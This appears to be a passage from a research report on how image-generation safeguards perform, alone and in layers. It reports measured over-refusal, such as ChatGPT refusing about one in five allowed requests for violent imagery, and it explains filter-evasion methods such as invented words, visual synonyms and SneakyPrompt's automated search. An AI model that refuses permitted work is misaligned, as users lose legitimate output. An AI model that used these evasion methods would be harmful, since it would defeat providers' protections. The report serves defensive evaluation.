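In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark. The scores below appear to be *F1 scores*, which combine precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. SafeGuard-VL is the team's own model, and GLM-4V-9B is a general-purpose model with no special safety training.

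| Classifier | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Hate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 78.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 44.6 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 0 | 22.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 72.9 | 57.5 | 15.0 | 24.1 | 47.3 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 81.9 | 59.2 | 27.9 | 24.9 | 56.5 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 89.0 | 70.5 | 55.2 | 50.6 | 72.2 |

The 2022 filter, with its 17 concepts, scored higher on sexual content than ShieldGemma 2, a newer and much larger model. All of the models were weak on hate, which often depends on what a symbol or gesture means. Google had also tested ShieldGemma 2 on part of this benchmark, after relabelling the pictures to fit its own policies, and the model's F1 score for sexual content was 64.2. The difference from 72.9 may come largely from the relabelling.

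The Stable Diffusion filter performs worse on a broader definition of harm. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested three classifiers on 400 generated images against labels that two annotators had agreed on. The filter matched 59.0% of the labels, a classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion project matched 73.5%, and a service identified only as the Moderation API matched 89.2%. If this was OpenAI's service, the result contrasts with Helff and colleagues' test, where OpenAI's moderation model had a balanced accuracy of 66.9%. Balanced accuracy gives the safe and unsafe groups equal weight, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

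Such differences affect every claim about how often an image model produces unsafe pictures. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image models on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures and ran four classifiers on the output, including LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma 2 and the Stable Diffusion filter. One model's unsafe rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier, but all four classifiers ranked the main models in the same order. Unsafe rates, including those reported for research rewriters, are therefore more reliable for comparing systems under the same classifier than as absolute figures.

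Errors can also affect some groups more than others. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) notes that nudity detectors tend to flag more pictures of women than of men, which would mean more refusals of harmless requests involving women. For *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South collected generated pictures that they considered harmful. ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of them safe at a threshold of 0.5. It missed some of these because it checked only three kinds of harm. But sexually explicit pictures, which it should cover, were the hardest for it to detect.

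Classifiers can make mistakes even in obvious cases. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a detector of nude body parts on images with easily recognisable nudity, paired with harmless images. Its overall accuracy was only 68–73%, and it both missed nudity and flagged harmless images.

### The same picture under different rules

A judge that accepts a written policy should change its verdict when the policy changes. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PolicyShiftGuard* with 265 pictures and 2,000 picture-policy pairs. Almost every picture was acceptable under some policies and prohibited under others. For example, one policy permits nudity in medical or educational settings, while a family-safety policy prohibits it everywhere.

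Three vision-language models first described the facts of each picture, such as whether it contained a real weapon, and the researchers settled disagreements by majority vote. Fixed rules then turned these facts into the correct answer for each policy. A judge earns credit on the "policy-shift score" below only for correctly handling a picture whose correct answer changes from one policy to another.

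| Judge | Accuracy | Policy-shift score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5 | 0.13 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 | 0.16 s |
| People | 89.0% | – | – |

The two specialised safety models were about as accurate as guessing, which would score about 50%, so they hardly used the policy at all. The test put ShieldGemma 2 at a particular disadvantage because each input contained seven policies, whereas Google had designed the model to take one at a time. The large general models did better but were slower.

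Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs with the same picture but different policies, and penalised it unless the stricter policy produced the higher harm score. Its accuracy dropped from 86.3% on the kinds of policy used in training to 69.9% on new ones. Gemini 3 Flash is slower but scored 78.3% on the new policies, so an operator that often rewrites its rules might still prefer it.

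### Pictures that are harmful because of their use

Most of these classifiers look for visibly offensive content. Current image models can also draw legible documents, diagrams and app screens, so a classifier can miss a harmful image, such as a forged bank record, because nothing in it looks shocking. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *functional visual harm* for the risk from what a picture enables people to do. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives dangerous advice about medication.

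They tested detectors on 500 generated pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful in this sense, and on 200 harmless pictures in the same formats:

| Detector (examining only the picture) | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
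| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate checks for each function | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate, so its output here barely helped tell them apart. Google says that harm arising from text combined with a picture is outside the model's scope, and the model's default policies don't mention forgery. LlavaGuard's result is more surprising, because its policy includes criminal planning.

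The last row is Zhu and colleagues' own method. It covers five harmful functions, such as fabricating evidence or simulating an app's interface. For each, it checks whether the picture has the relevant content, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the design supports the harmful use. It then checks for context that makes the picture harmless. The method uses an average of 1.57 model calls per picture. Zhu and colleagues defined both the five functions and the checks for them, so their method had an advantage on this test. Because the test included only 200 harmless pictures, a measured false positive rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

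### Identity, consent, age and context

Some rules depend on facts that aren't in the picture, such as who a person is. A classifier can recognise a famous face because many labelled photographs of it exist. To measure how often DALL·E 3 drew public figures, OpenAI used a classifier to find faces, GPT-4 to identify them and people to review the results. With 500 machine-written prompts asking for public figures, 2.5% of the early model's pictures showed one, compared with none at launch.

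The same approach can't identify a private person whose face the model has never learned. A generated face may also resemble a stranger by chance. When a user uploads a photograph for editing, the provider at least knows from the upload, though not from the finished picture, that a real person may be involved.

Consent is even harder to check, because a picture made with the person's agreement can look identical to one made without it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI "nudification" on 4chan, required separate tools to detect nudity, AI generation, edits that undress someone, and celebrities. The undressing detector, trained on 164 pictures, made no errors on 42 others, but that is too few for a reliable estimate of its accuracy. Even a perfect detector would identify only the edit, not whether the person agreed to it. A provider that relies on the picture alone therefore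 has to prohibit a whole class of images, such as sexual images of real people, including those whose subjects would have agreed.

A generated person has no actual age, so a classifier can only estimate how old the person looks. Stable Diffusion's filter therefore applies stricter thresholds to anyone who resembles a child, which makes false positives more likely for adults who look young. These comparisons do not measure how well classifiers detect sexual images of children. Friedrich and colleagues state that they could not legally train or test on this or other illegal content, such as non-consensual intimate images, and Qu and colleagues' dataset contains no child sexual abuse material. Testing classifiers on such material would require specially authorised procedures.

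A classifier can sometimes use context from outside the picture. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% of the harmful pictures when it examined only the picture and 43.0% when it also had the prompt, with no false positives in either case. ShieldGemma 2 can't use a conversation this way because Google designed it to classify single pictures. But a prompt contains only what the user chooses to write. A fake invoice for a fraud-awareness course can be identical to one meant for a victim, and a user planning fraud can claim to be teaching the course.

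## What the layers achieve together

A prohibited image reaches the user only if every layer misses it, whereas a harmless request fails if any one layer blocks it. Each added layer therefore tends to lower the overall miss rate and raise the overall false positive rate. The size of both effects depends on whether the layers make mistakes on the same requests.

### Multiplying the rates

Suppose that a service has three layers with miss rates *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃. If the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the miss rates multiply:

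overall miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃

Miss rates of 20%, 30% and 10% give 0.6%, so three mediocre layers can make a strong system. A harmless request has to pass all three layers, so here the pass rates multiply. With *f* for each layer's false positive rate:

overall false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × (1 − *f*₃)

If three layers each block 2% of harmless requests independently, together they block 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%. If all three block the same harmless requests, the total stays at 2%. Overlapping mistakes therefore mean fewer harmless requests are blocked, but they make the layers much worse at stopping harm.

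### Requests that every layer finds hard

Real layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because some requests are hard for all of them. A visual synonym, for instance, can get past several checks that all examine the text. In this invented case, 5% of harmful requests are of this hard kind:

| Harmful requests | Layer 1 misses | Layer 2 misses | Layer 3 misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
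| Ordinary (95%) | 20% | 30% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Hard (5%) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |
| All | 23.5% | 33% | 14% | 4.2% |

Testing each layer separately would give the average miss rates in the last row. Multiplying them gives a combined miss rate of 1.1%, but the true rate is 4.2%, almost four times as high. Hard requests make up 5% of harmful requests but 86% of those that get through.

The later layers also do worse in the system than when tested alone. Layer 3 misses 14% of all harmful requests but 43% of those that the first two layers let through, because so many of these are hard to detect.

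Improving a layer on requests it already handles well does little to reduce the overall miss rate. If layer 3 missed 5% of ordinary requests instead of 10%, the overall rate would fall from 4.2% to 3.9%. If it instead missed only 45% of the hard requests, the overall rate would fall to 2.4%. An operator choosing an additional layer should therefore give more weight to its performance on requests that the existing layers miss than to its average accuracy.

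Suppose the service receives a million requests and one in 1,000 is harmful. The layers block 958 of the 1,000 harmful requests and let 42 through. At a false positive rate of 5.9%, they also block about 58,700 harmless requests, so about 98% of the blocked requests are harmless.

Small percentages matter at the scale of current services. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion pictures a week with its tools. If each request produced one picture, safeguards that blocked just 1% of harmless requests would block about 40 million of them a week.

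### Repeated attempts

These rates describe a single attempt. If every attempt has the same independent chance *m* of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

With *m* = 4.2%, someone who picks a new harmful request at random for each of ten attempts would get at least one through 35% of the time. The odds are different for someone who repeats one request, because it stays ordinary or hard on every attempt. An ordinary request has a 6% chance of getting through within ten attempts, while a hard one has a 93% chance within two. The average chance for ten attempts at the same request is about 10.5%.

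Even this assumes that each layer produces a fresh result on every attempt. A blocklist returns the same result for the same text, so resubmitting a prompt unchanged helps only against layers whose results vary. Retrying can also help harmless users, unless a fixed rule caused the refusal.

A user who keeps rewording a refused request, rather than just repeating it, is in effect searching for the hard group and can keep sending similar requests after finding it. The miss rate for that user is then 73%, although the operator's tests still show 4.2%. Tests with a fixed set of prompts can't measure protection against this kind of search.

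Providers can look at a user's whole history rather than each request alone. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes combining automated and human review for biological misuse. OpenAI suspends some of the accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

### The order of DALL·E 3's layers, seen from outside

Villa and colleagues used response times and other outside evidence to reconstruct the order in which DALL·E 3 applied its checks:

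1. A language model refuses the request or rewrites it.
2. A text filter checks the revised prompt, perhaps with a blocklist, a trained classifier or a comparison of meanings.
3. The text encoder produces the embedding, and a filter may compare it with those of prohibited concepts.
4. The image model draws the picture, and an image classifier checks it, possibly along with facial recognition.

DALL·E 2 had no language model, so its text filter worked directly on the user's prompt. In Microsoft's documentation for DALL·E 3 on Azure, filtering also came after rewriting, which supports this part of the reconstruction.

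The researchers had no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They think their evidence supports the order of the filters, but some of the mechanisms they suggest come from earlier research and OpenAI's system cards. The evidence for a check on finished pictures is fairly good, because some rejections arrived only after a picture would normally have been ready. The embedding filter is more speculative, as it is one possible explanation for DALL·E 2's slower rejections.

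If the language model rewrites the prompt before the text filter checks it, the filter's result depends on the rewrite. When rewriting makes the wording milder but keeps the subject, as with the starving child, the filter has weaker evidence than the user's own words would have given it, and only the image check can examine what the image model drew. Testing the two text layers separately on users' original prompts would miss this effect.

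### What DALL·E 3's public-figure tests can establish

OpenAI's two tests on public figures measured DALL·E 3's safeguards together. One used 500 prompts that GPT-4 wrote, and the other used 500 prompts from real use.

On GPT-4's prompts, pictures of public figures fell from 2.5% to none, but some safeguards, such as rewriting, were probably already working when the 2.5% was measured. OpenAI writes that the early model could reliably draw public figures on direct request, so 2.5% would be surprisingly low for a system with no safeguards. If so, the test would measure the effect of what OpenAI added after the trial: refusals by ChatGPT, more names on the blocklist and an output classifier for public figures.

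The launch system may also still produce public figures occasionally, even though the test found none. If the test produced one picture per prompt, finding none in 500 pictures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Only three or four real-use prompts (0.7%) still produced a public figure, so the true rate for such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%.

The prompts from real use may have been harder because they were less explicit. GPT-4 wrote direct requests for public figures, which should be easier for ChatGPT and the blocklist to catch. In the trial with early users, about 3,500 pictures contained public figures, and users had not always named them. OpenAI doesn't report how often the early version drew public figures from the 500 real-use prompts, so there is no before-and-after comparison for those prompts.

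The card gives enough data to calculate what share of the requests reaching each stage was stopped there. ChatGPT forwarded 66.2% of the real-use prompts to the image component, which refused 43.8% of these. About 1.9% of the prompts that then produced a picture produced one of a public figure. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 169 prompts that ChatGPT refused would also have been stopped by the image component. ChatGPT's refusals added very little if that number is 160 but were essential if it is only 50, and the published results fit both possibilities.

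Measuring each layer's contribution would require running every layer on the same prompts, including those that another layer had refused. OpenAI also didn't report how many refusals in these tests were unnecessary, though some of the refused prompts might have produced pictures without any public figure.

The same tests would no longer measure failure in the newer systems, because a picture that counted as a failure in 2023 could be a correct result in 2025. When OpenAI released 4o image generation in March 2025, it began allowing pictures of adult public figures, subject to its rules on matters such as violence and erotic content, and let public figures opt out.

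### Adding chat refusals to 4o image generation

OpenAI's 2025 addendum compares two versions of the safeguards on harm and on *over-refusal*, the refusal of requests that the provider's own policy allows. One blocks prompts after ChatGPT has called the image tool and also blocks finished pictures. The other adds ChatGPT's own refusals before the call.

OpenAI used three kinds of test. Outside testers tried to get around the safeguards, and the company turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. It also generated thousands of artificial conversations from its policies and assembled text prompts that reflected real-world use. OpenAI reports success rates, which the table converts into failure rates:

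| Test | Unsafe output, blocking only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, blocking only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Artificial conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the outside testers' conversations, chat refusals removed about a third of the remaining unsafe outputs but more than doubled over-refusal. The tradeoff was worse in the artificial conversations, where unsafe outputs fell by 0.6 percentage points and over-refusal rose by 6.9. On the real-world prompts, chat refusals hardly changed either rate.

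These differences don't show how many harmless users lose out for each harmful picture prevented. OpenAI doesn't say how many test requests were allowed and how many prohibited, so the two kinds of percentage may refer to groups of very different sizes.

The real-world prompts have the highest unsafe rate, which is odd. OpenAI intended the set to be representative of production, but also drew it from across its safety categories, so it may contain far more sensitive requests than ordinary traffic. The 7% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all ChatGPT pictures that broke the rules.

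The effect of chat refusals varied greatly with the subject. These are the results for the outside testers' conversations in two categories:

| Category | Conversations | Unsafe output, without → with chat refusals | Over-refusal, without → with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | 364 | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful imagery | 1,266 | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |

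Chat refusals nearly halved the unsafe rate for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, but ChatGPT also wrongly refused about one in five allowed requests. OpenAI's policy generally permits violence in artistic and fictional settings, while the chat model's refusals come from its broader safety training. ChatGPT may therefore have applied a stricter standard than the image policy required.

Chat refusals produced no change in a third category, instructions for illicit activities, but it contained only 25 conversations. In a larger artificial set of 309, the unsafe rate fell from 2.8% to 2.3%, while over-refusal doubled from 2.6% to 5.2%.

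The addendum gives no results with all safeguards off, and it doesn't separate the effects of prompt blocking and output blocking. It therefore measures the benefits and drawbacks of adding chat refusals, but not those of the other two layers.

In another check, OpenAI accepted false positives on purpose. At launch, it did not allow edits to uploaded photographs of children, so a classifier sorted uploads into photorealistic children, photorealistic adults and everything else. OpenAI set the classifier to treat borderline cases as children. In a test with nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the photorealistic children, but 20% of the images it labelled that way were something else. An adult who looks young could therefore be unable to edit a picture of themselves, and no later layer can undo that refusal.

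### Two checks on the same pictures

For Images 2.0, OpenAI recorded which prohibited pictures the image check and the prompt check would each have caught. Because both checks judged the same cases, the results can be compared with what independence would predict. The last two rows of the table are the most useful for this:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules before any check | 22.0% | 6.7% |
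| Of these, missed by the image check | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Of these, missed by the prompt check | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Missed by both, if independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed by both, as measured | 3.9% | 12.5% |

If the two checks failed independently, about 20 pictures would have got past both in instant mode, but 27 did. The prompt check missed 31% of the pictures the image check missed, compared with 22% of those the image check caught. This suggests that the checks share some weakness, though the numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the gap. In thinking mode, the expected number was about 56, and the actual number was 58.

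The two checks were thus much closer to independent than the layers in the invented example. That is a good reason to keep both.

Thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited pictures than instant mode, but both checks were worse at catching those that remained. If the checks had worked as well as in instant mode, about 0.26% of all thinking-mode pictures would have been prohibited and undetected. The measured share was 0.84%, almost the same as instant mode's 0.87%. Thinking mode probably turned the more obvious requests into safe pictures and left the difficult ones, as the first layers did in the invented example. OpenAI's figures therefore show little overlap between the two checks within each mode, but considerable overlap between what thinking mode fails to make safe and what the checks fail to detect.

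The automated grader adds another uncertainty. A language model's judgement can vary, so OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements on each picture. Repetition reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the grader and both checks miss the same kind of harm, those pictures count as safe and never enter the table, which would make the system look safer than it is.

### Different harms in Images 2.5

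OpenAI tested both versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts that it again designed to provoke violations. OpenAI sorted each result into a safe picture, a block or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen:

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

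Both new models produced more safe pictures and triggered fewer blocks than Images 2.0. The differences in unsafe pictures shown were not statistically significant, overall or in any category, so the last column doesn't establish that Images 2.5 is safer.

The measured failure rate for Images 2.0 varies, from 1.64% here to about half that in the model's own card. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grading or the safeguards between the two tests.

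The layers shared the work very differently depending on the type of harm. These are some of the results for Sunburst:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Blocking provided almost all the protection against sexual requests. Most wrongdoing prompts led to a safe picture, but when they didn't, the checks were much less reliable than for sexual requests. Of the results that were either blocked or unsafe, about 22% were unsafe pictures shown to users for wrongdoing, compared with 0.6% for sexual content. The real miss rates could be higher, because some blocked prompts might have produced safe pictures.

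The lower rates for sexual content are consistent with the long effort to build nudity classifiers, while wrongdoing includes pictures whose harm depends on how they are used. But the rates are based on only a few unsafe pictures. The published percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, for which Images 2.0 showed six unsafe pictures, Sunburst seven and Flare eight. Those for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, for which Images 2.0 showed four, Sunburst one and Flare two.

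OpenAI published no over-refusal rate in the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5. The lower share of blocks in the newer test is encouraging, but all of that test's prompts were meant to provoke violations, so it didn't measure how often the same safeguards refuse harmless requests from ordinary users.

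## Why a filter and an image model can read the same prompt differently

A text filter classifies a prompt as acceptable or prohibited, while an image model generates a picture from it. Developers usually train the filter on texts labelled acceptable or prohibited, and the image model on pictures with captions. Neither kind of training makes the two models interpret a phrase the same way. A *filter-generator mismatch* is a difference between how the filter interprets a prompt and what the image model draws from it.

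When a filter and an image model interpret a prompt differently, the image model tends to draw the unexpected thing repeatedly, whereas an unlucky random seed produces an odd picture once. The filter can then miss a harmful prompt or block a harmless one.

A filter and an image model can interpret ordinary words differently. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that DALL·E 2 sometimes drew both senses of an ambiguous noun in one picture. Given a sentence about a bat, it could draw both the animal and the wooden club, where a reader would settle on one. It also sometimes used a single word both to draw one object and to change the look of another. A filter that assigns each word one meaning can't predict such pictures.

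### How an invented word can produce birds

Made-up words give the clearest examples. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked DALL·E 2 for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The model was bad at lettering, so the subtitles were gibberish. When the researchers used pieces of that gibberish as prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A blocklist that banned the word "bird" would have let the second phrase through. That phrase also worked inside longer prompts, such as one for a cartoon, although it sometimes produced flying insects instead.

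The way the text encoder splits words is probably part of the explanation. DALL·E 2 used CLIP, whose tokens come from *byte-pair encoding*, which starts with very small units of text and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain in several fragments. Even a string that nobody has written before splits into fragments from the vocabulary. Training adjusted the numbers for each fragment using the words it appeared in, and the encoder combines these numbers into an embedding as it would for any other text.

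According to *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary*, "apoploe" may split into "apo", "plo" and "e". Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, notes that the scientific names of two bird families, Apodidae and Ploceidae, begin with "apo" and "plo". If those names appeared in captions of bird pictures, the model could have learned to associate those fragments with birds. Millière offers this as a possible explanation and did not test it on the model's internals.

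Millière invented words to show that fragments of real words can carry meaning. "Uccoisegeljaros" joins pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for birds, and DALL·E 2 drew birds from it. "Woldenbüchel" only resembles a German place name, but it produced views of a German or Austrian village. "Flyosus wingensis", which combines English fragments with Latin-looking endings, produced flying insects.

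The same word can produce different images in another model. "Farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL·E 2 but mushrooms in DALL·E mini, a smaller model with a different design and tokenizer. Another word, built to produce birds, produced houses in DALL·E mini. Both the word and the houses looked somewhat French, so the model may have responded to the word's overall look instead of its fragments. There is no particular reason to expect a text filter with another tokenizer and different training data to associate the word with birds.

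Millière suspects that larger models may be more vulnerable because they learn more associations in more languages. But the paper shows sample pictures rather than success rates, and a comparison of two very different models can't isolate the effect of size.

### Tests of blends and nonsense words

For fragments to work this way, an image model has to draw something sensible from an embedding that belongs to no existing word. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, tested this by mixing the embeddings of two prompts, each naming one object:

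mixed embedding = *r* × embedding of A + (1 − *r*) × embedding of B

With *r* at 0.5, the mixture lies halfway between the two. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate ten pictures from each mixture. At the halfway point, 62% of the pairs produced at least two pictures that contained both concepts. For example, "calf" and "cave" gave a calf in a cave, and "armour" and "spider" gave an armoured spider. When one word made up only a tenth of the mixture, the share fell to 14% if that word was A and 26% if it was B. Two pictures in ten is a lenient standard, and the researchers mixed the embeddings directly rather than typing invented words. But the result makes it plausible that an unknown string can take on the meanings of several known words.

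Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used the invented words themselves as prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 16 pictures from each of 354 strings. A string's score was the share of its pictures whose closest match, among all 5,664 pictures, came from the same string. If the pictures had been unrelated to the strings, the expected score would have been about 0.003.

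| Kind of string | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words with familiar English clusters, such as "cr-" or "-oid" | 200 | 0.371 |
| Random pronounceable strings | 100 | 0.209 |
| Unpronounceable strings of consonants | 50 | 0.141 |
| Known words, such as "mushroom" | 4 | 0.672 |

The familiar clusters clearly helped. The gap between the pronounceable and unpronounceable strings was small enough to be due to chance, so being pronounceable may not matter.

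Fraser attributes the effect to the associations of sound clusters, such as "cr-" in "crash" and "crush". But real words contained in the invented ones may explain at least some of it. Seven of the invented words got a perfect score, and Fraser disqualified "crashor" and "groomus" because they contain "crash" and "groom". Yet two of the three words Fraser kept as genuine inventions, "crashax" and "broomix", also contain real words, "crash" and "broom".

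Other evidence about sound is mixed. People tend to match the invented word "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. *Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) found strong evidence of the same pattern in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) partly contradicts this, because its results for CLIP depended on how the researchers ran the test. Familiar fragments are therefore the safer explanation for how image models read most invented words.

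### The dispute over a "hidden vocabulary"

Daras and Dimakis claimed that DALL·E 2 seemed to have its own vocabulary. Huyghe's *DALL·E 2 AI program baffles scientists by inventing new language* reports that research analyst Benjamin Hilton disagreed, attributing the results to chance or, at most, to the bird phrase looking like a Latin species name. Daras replied that the words worked in easy prompts but not in hard ones. In HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, he argued that unpredictable behaviour would be a serious security problem even if it happened one time in ten.

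The disagreement is partly about what counts as a vocabulary. Words in a language keep roughly the same meaning from one sentence to the next, and people can combine them. DALL·E 2's gibberish phrases had these properties only some of the time. A four-word phrase that supposedly meant "bugs" produced bugs or pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. When Daras and Dimakis combined it with the bird phrase, some pictures showed birds eating bugs and others did not.

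An article in The Conversation adds that few people had access to DALL·E 2 at the time, and that those who did could choose which pictures to share. The model also had to produce a picture even when a prompt made no sense, and viewers could then find a meaning in it. But chance and Latin names don't explain everything. According to the article, removing single letters from the gibberish changed the pictures in very specific ways.

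Leftover associations explain the evidence better than a language does. For someone designing a filter, what to call the effect matters less than how reliably a string works and how hard it is to find. The 2022 gibberish was unreliable and hard to find. Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that robust examples took a lot of experimentation, and Millière did not consider their method a particularly worrying risk. Words that people construct deliberately or that a program finds automatically are a greater concern.

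A rewriting model can remove this mismatch by replacing the invented word with ordinary ones. If it writes "birds", a filter placed after it can check the same word the image model draws from. GuardT2I does something similar when it turns an embedding back into plain text. But if the rewriting model treats the invented word as a name and copies it, the mismatch remains.

### SneakyPrompt

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui et al., 2023) automated the search for wording that gets past a filter while preserving the picture's original meaning. Preserving the meaning is harder than getting past the filter. Three older methods, designed only to fool text classifiers, also got 94–100% of their prompts past Stable Diffusion's default filter, but their pictures matched the original request less closely.

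The researchers tested SneakyPrompt on 200 prohibited prompts. To demonstrate the problem without explicit pictures, they also used 100 prompts about cats and dogs with a classifier that banned both animals. In the table, "re-use" means sending a successful prompt again later.

| Filter | What it examines | Success in the search | Success on re-use | Average requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
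| Stable Diffusion's default filter | Picture | 100% | 69% | 9.5 |
| Word list | Prompt | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 79% | 100% | 19.7 |
| Image classifier | Picture | 100% | 72% | 17.2 |
| Classifier using CLIP's image embeddings | Picture | 100% | 70% | 22.3 |
| Cat-and-dog classifier | Picture | 99% | 59% | 17.3 |
| DALL·E 2's own safeguards | Unknown | 57% | 100% | 24.5 |

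The preprint defines the success rate as successes divided by requests. The 100% for Stable Diffusion's filter can't fit that definition, since each success took more than nine requests on average. The figures are more likely the share of prompts for which the search eventually succeeded. The search used an automatic similarity score, not a human judge, to check whether the picture had kept its meaning.

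Re-used prompts passed text filters every time because the same text gets the same result until the operator changes the filter. An image filter checks a new picture each time, because the model starts from a new seed. The search also inflates the first figure, because it keeps trying until one picture passes, so some of its successes are due to luck. If 70% of the pictures from a prompt would pass the filter, the search records that prompt as a success once one picture gets through, but a later attempt has only a 70% chance of passing.

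A re-use rate of about 70% still means poor protection. If every prompt had a 70% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, at least one of two attempts would succeed 91% of the time.

DALL·E 2's re-use rate of 100% suggests that its safeguards relied mainly on the text, which is consistent with the blocklist and slower filter that Villa and colleagues inferred from its response times. But the pictures made on re-use had lost much of their original meaning. Yang and colleagues compared each set of pictures with a collection of real explicit images using *FID*, a score that is lower for more similar sets. Pictures made from the original prompts on Stable Diffusion scored 113, and unrelated pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. DALL·E 2's pictures scored 187 during the search and 243 on re-use, the latter closer to the score for cats and dogs. DALL·E 2's own style may account for part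 of the difference, but the 57% still doesn't mean that its pictures were as explicit as Stable Diffusion's.

The team also concluded that larger filters resist the search better. Among the filters tested on Stable Diffusion, the search succeeded least often against the text classifier, which was by far the largest. But the smallest trained filter in that group required the most requests, so the type of filter may matter as much as its size.

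*Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) re-tested SneakyPrompt against a text classifier built on DistilBERT, the same small language model as in the original study. A third of SneakyPrompt's prompts passed the classifier, and 9–13%, depending on the image model, produced a prohibited picture when each prompt generated a single image.

DALL·E 2 had no rewriting step, so the original experiments did not test one. A rewriter should make this kind of search harder, because the wording the program found would no longer reach the text encoder unchanged. The revised prompt also varies from one attempt to the next, so the program would get less consistent feedback. A rewriter that preserves unfamiliar words would offer less protection.

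### Different things that look the same

Visual synonyms work because different things can look alike, and they don't depend on odd behaviour in the text encoder. The image model draws exactly what the words describe, but red paint on a floor can look the same as blood. A text filter responds to the word "paint", even though a viewer may see blood, depending on the shape and what surrounds it.

Blocking the synonym itself works badly because people often use such words innocently. "Red liquid" in a glass at a picnic is probably juice, while beside an injured person it suggests blood, so a filter has to judge the whole scene. In its DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI distinguishes visual synonyms, where the user wants the prohibited image, from innocent prompts that happen to produce suggestive images. This distinction matters when deciding whether to refuse the user, but a filter that examines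 only the wording may be unable to make it.

A rewriting model can replace a visual synonym with the name of what it depicts, which a later filter can detect, but the synonym remains if the model copies the phrase. The model can also create a similar mismatch by replacing a sensitive word or name with a description that still leads to a prohibited image, as sometimes happened with public figures in the early version of DALL·E 3.

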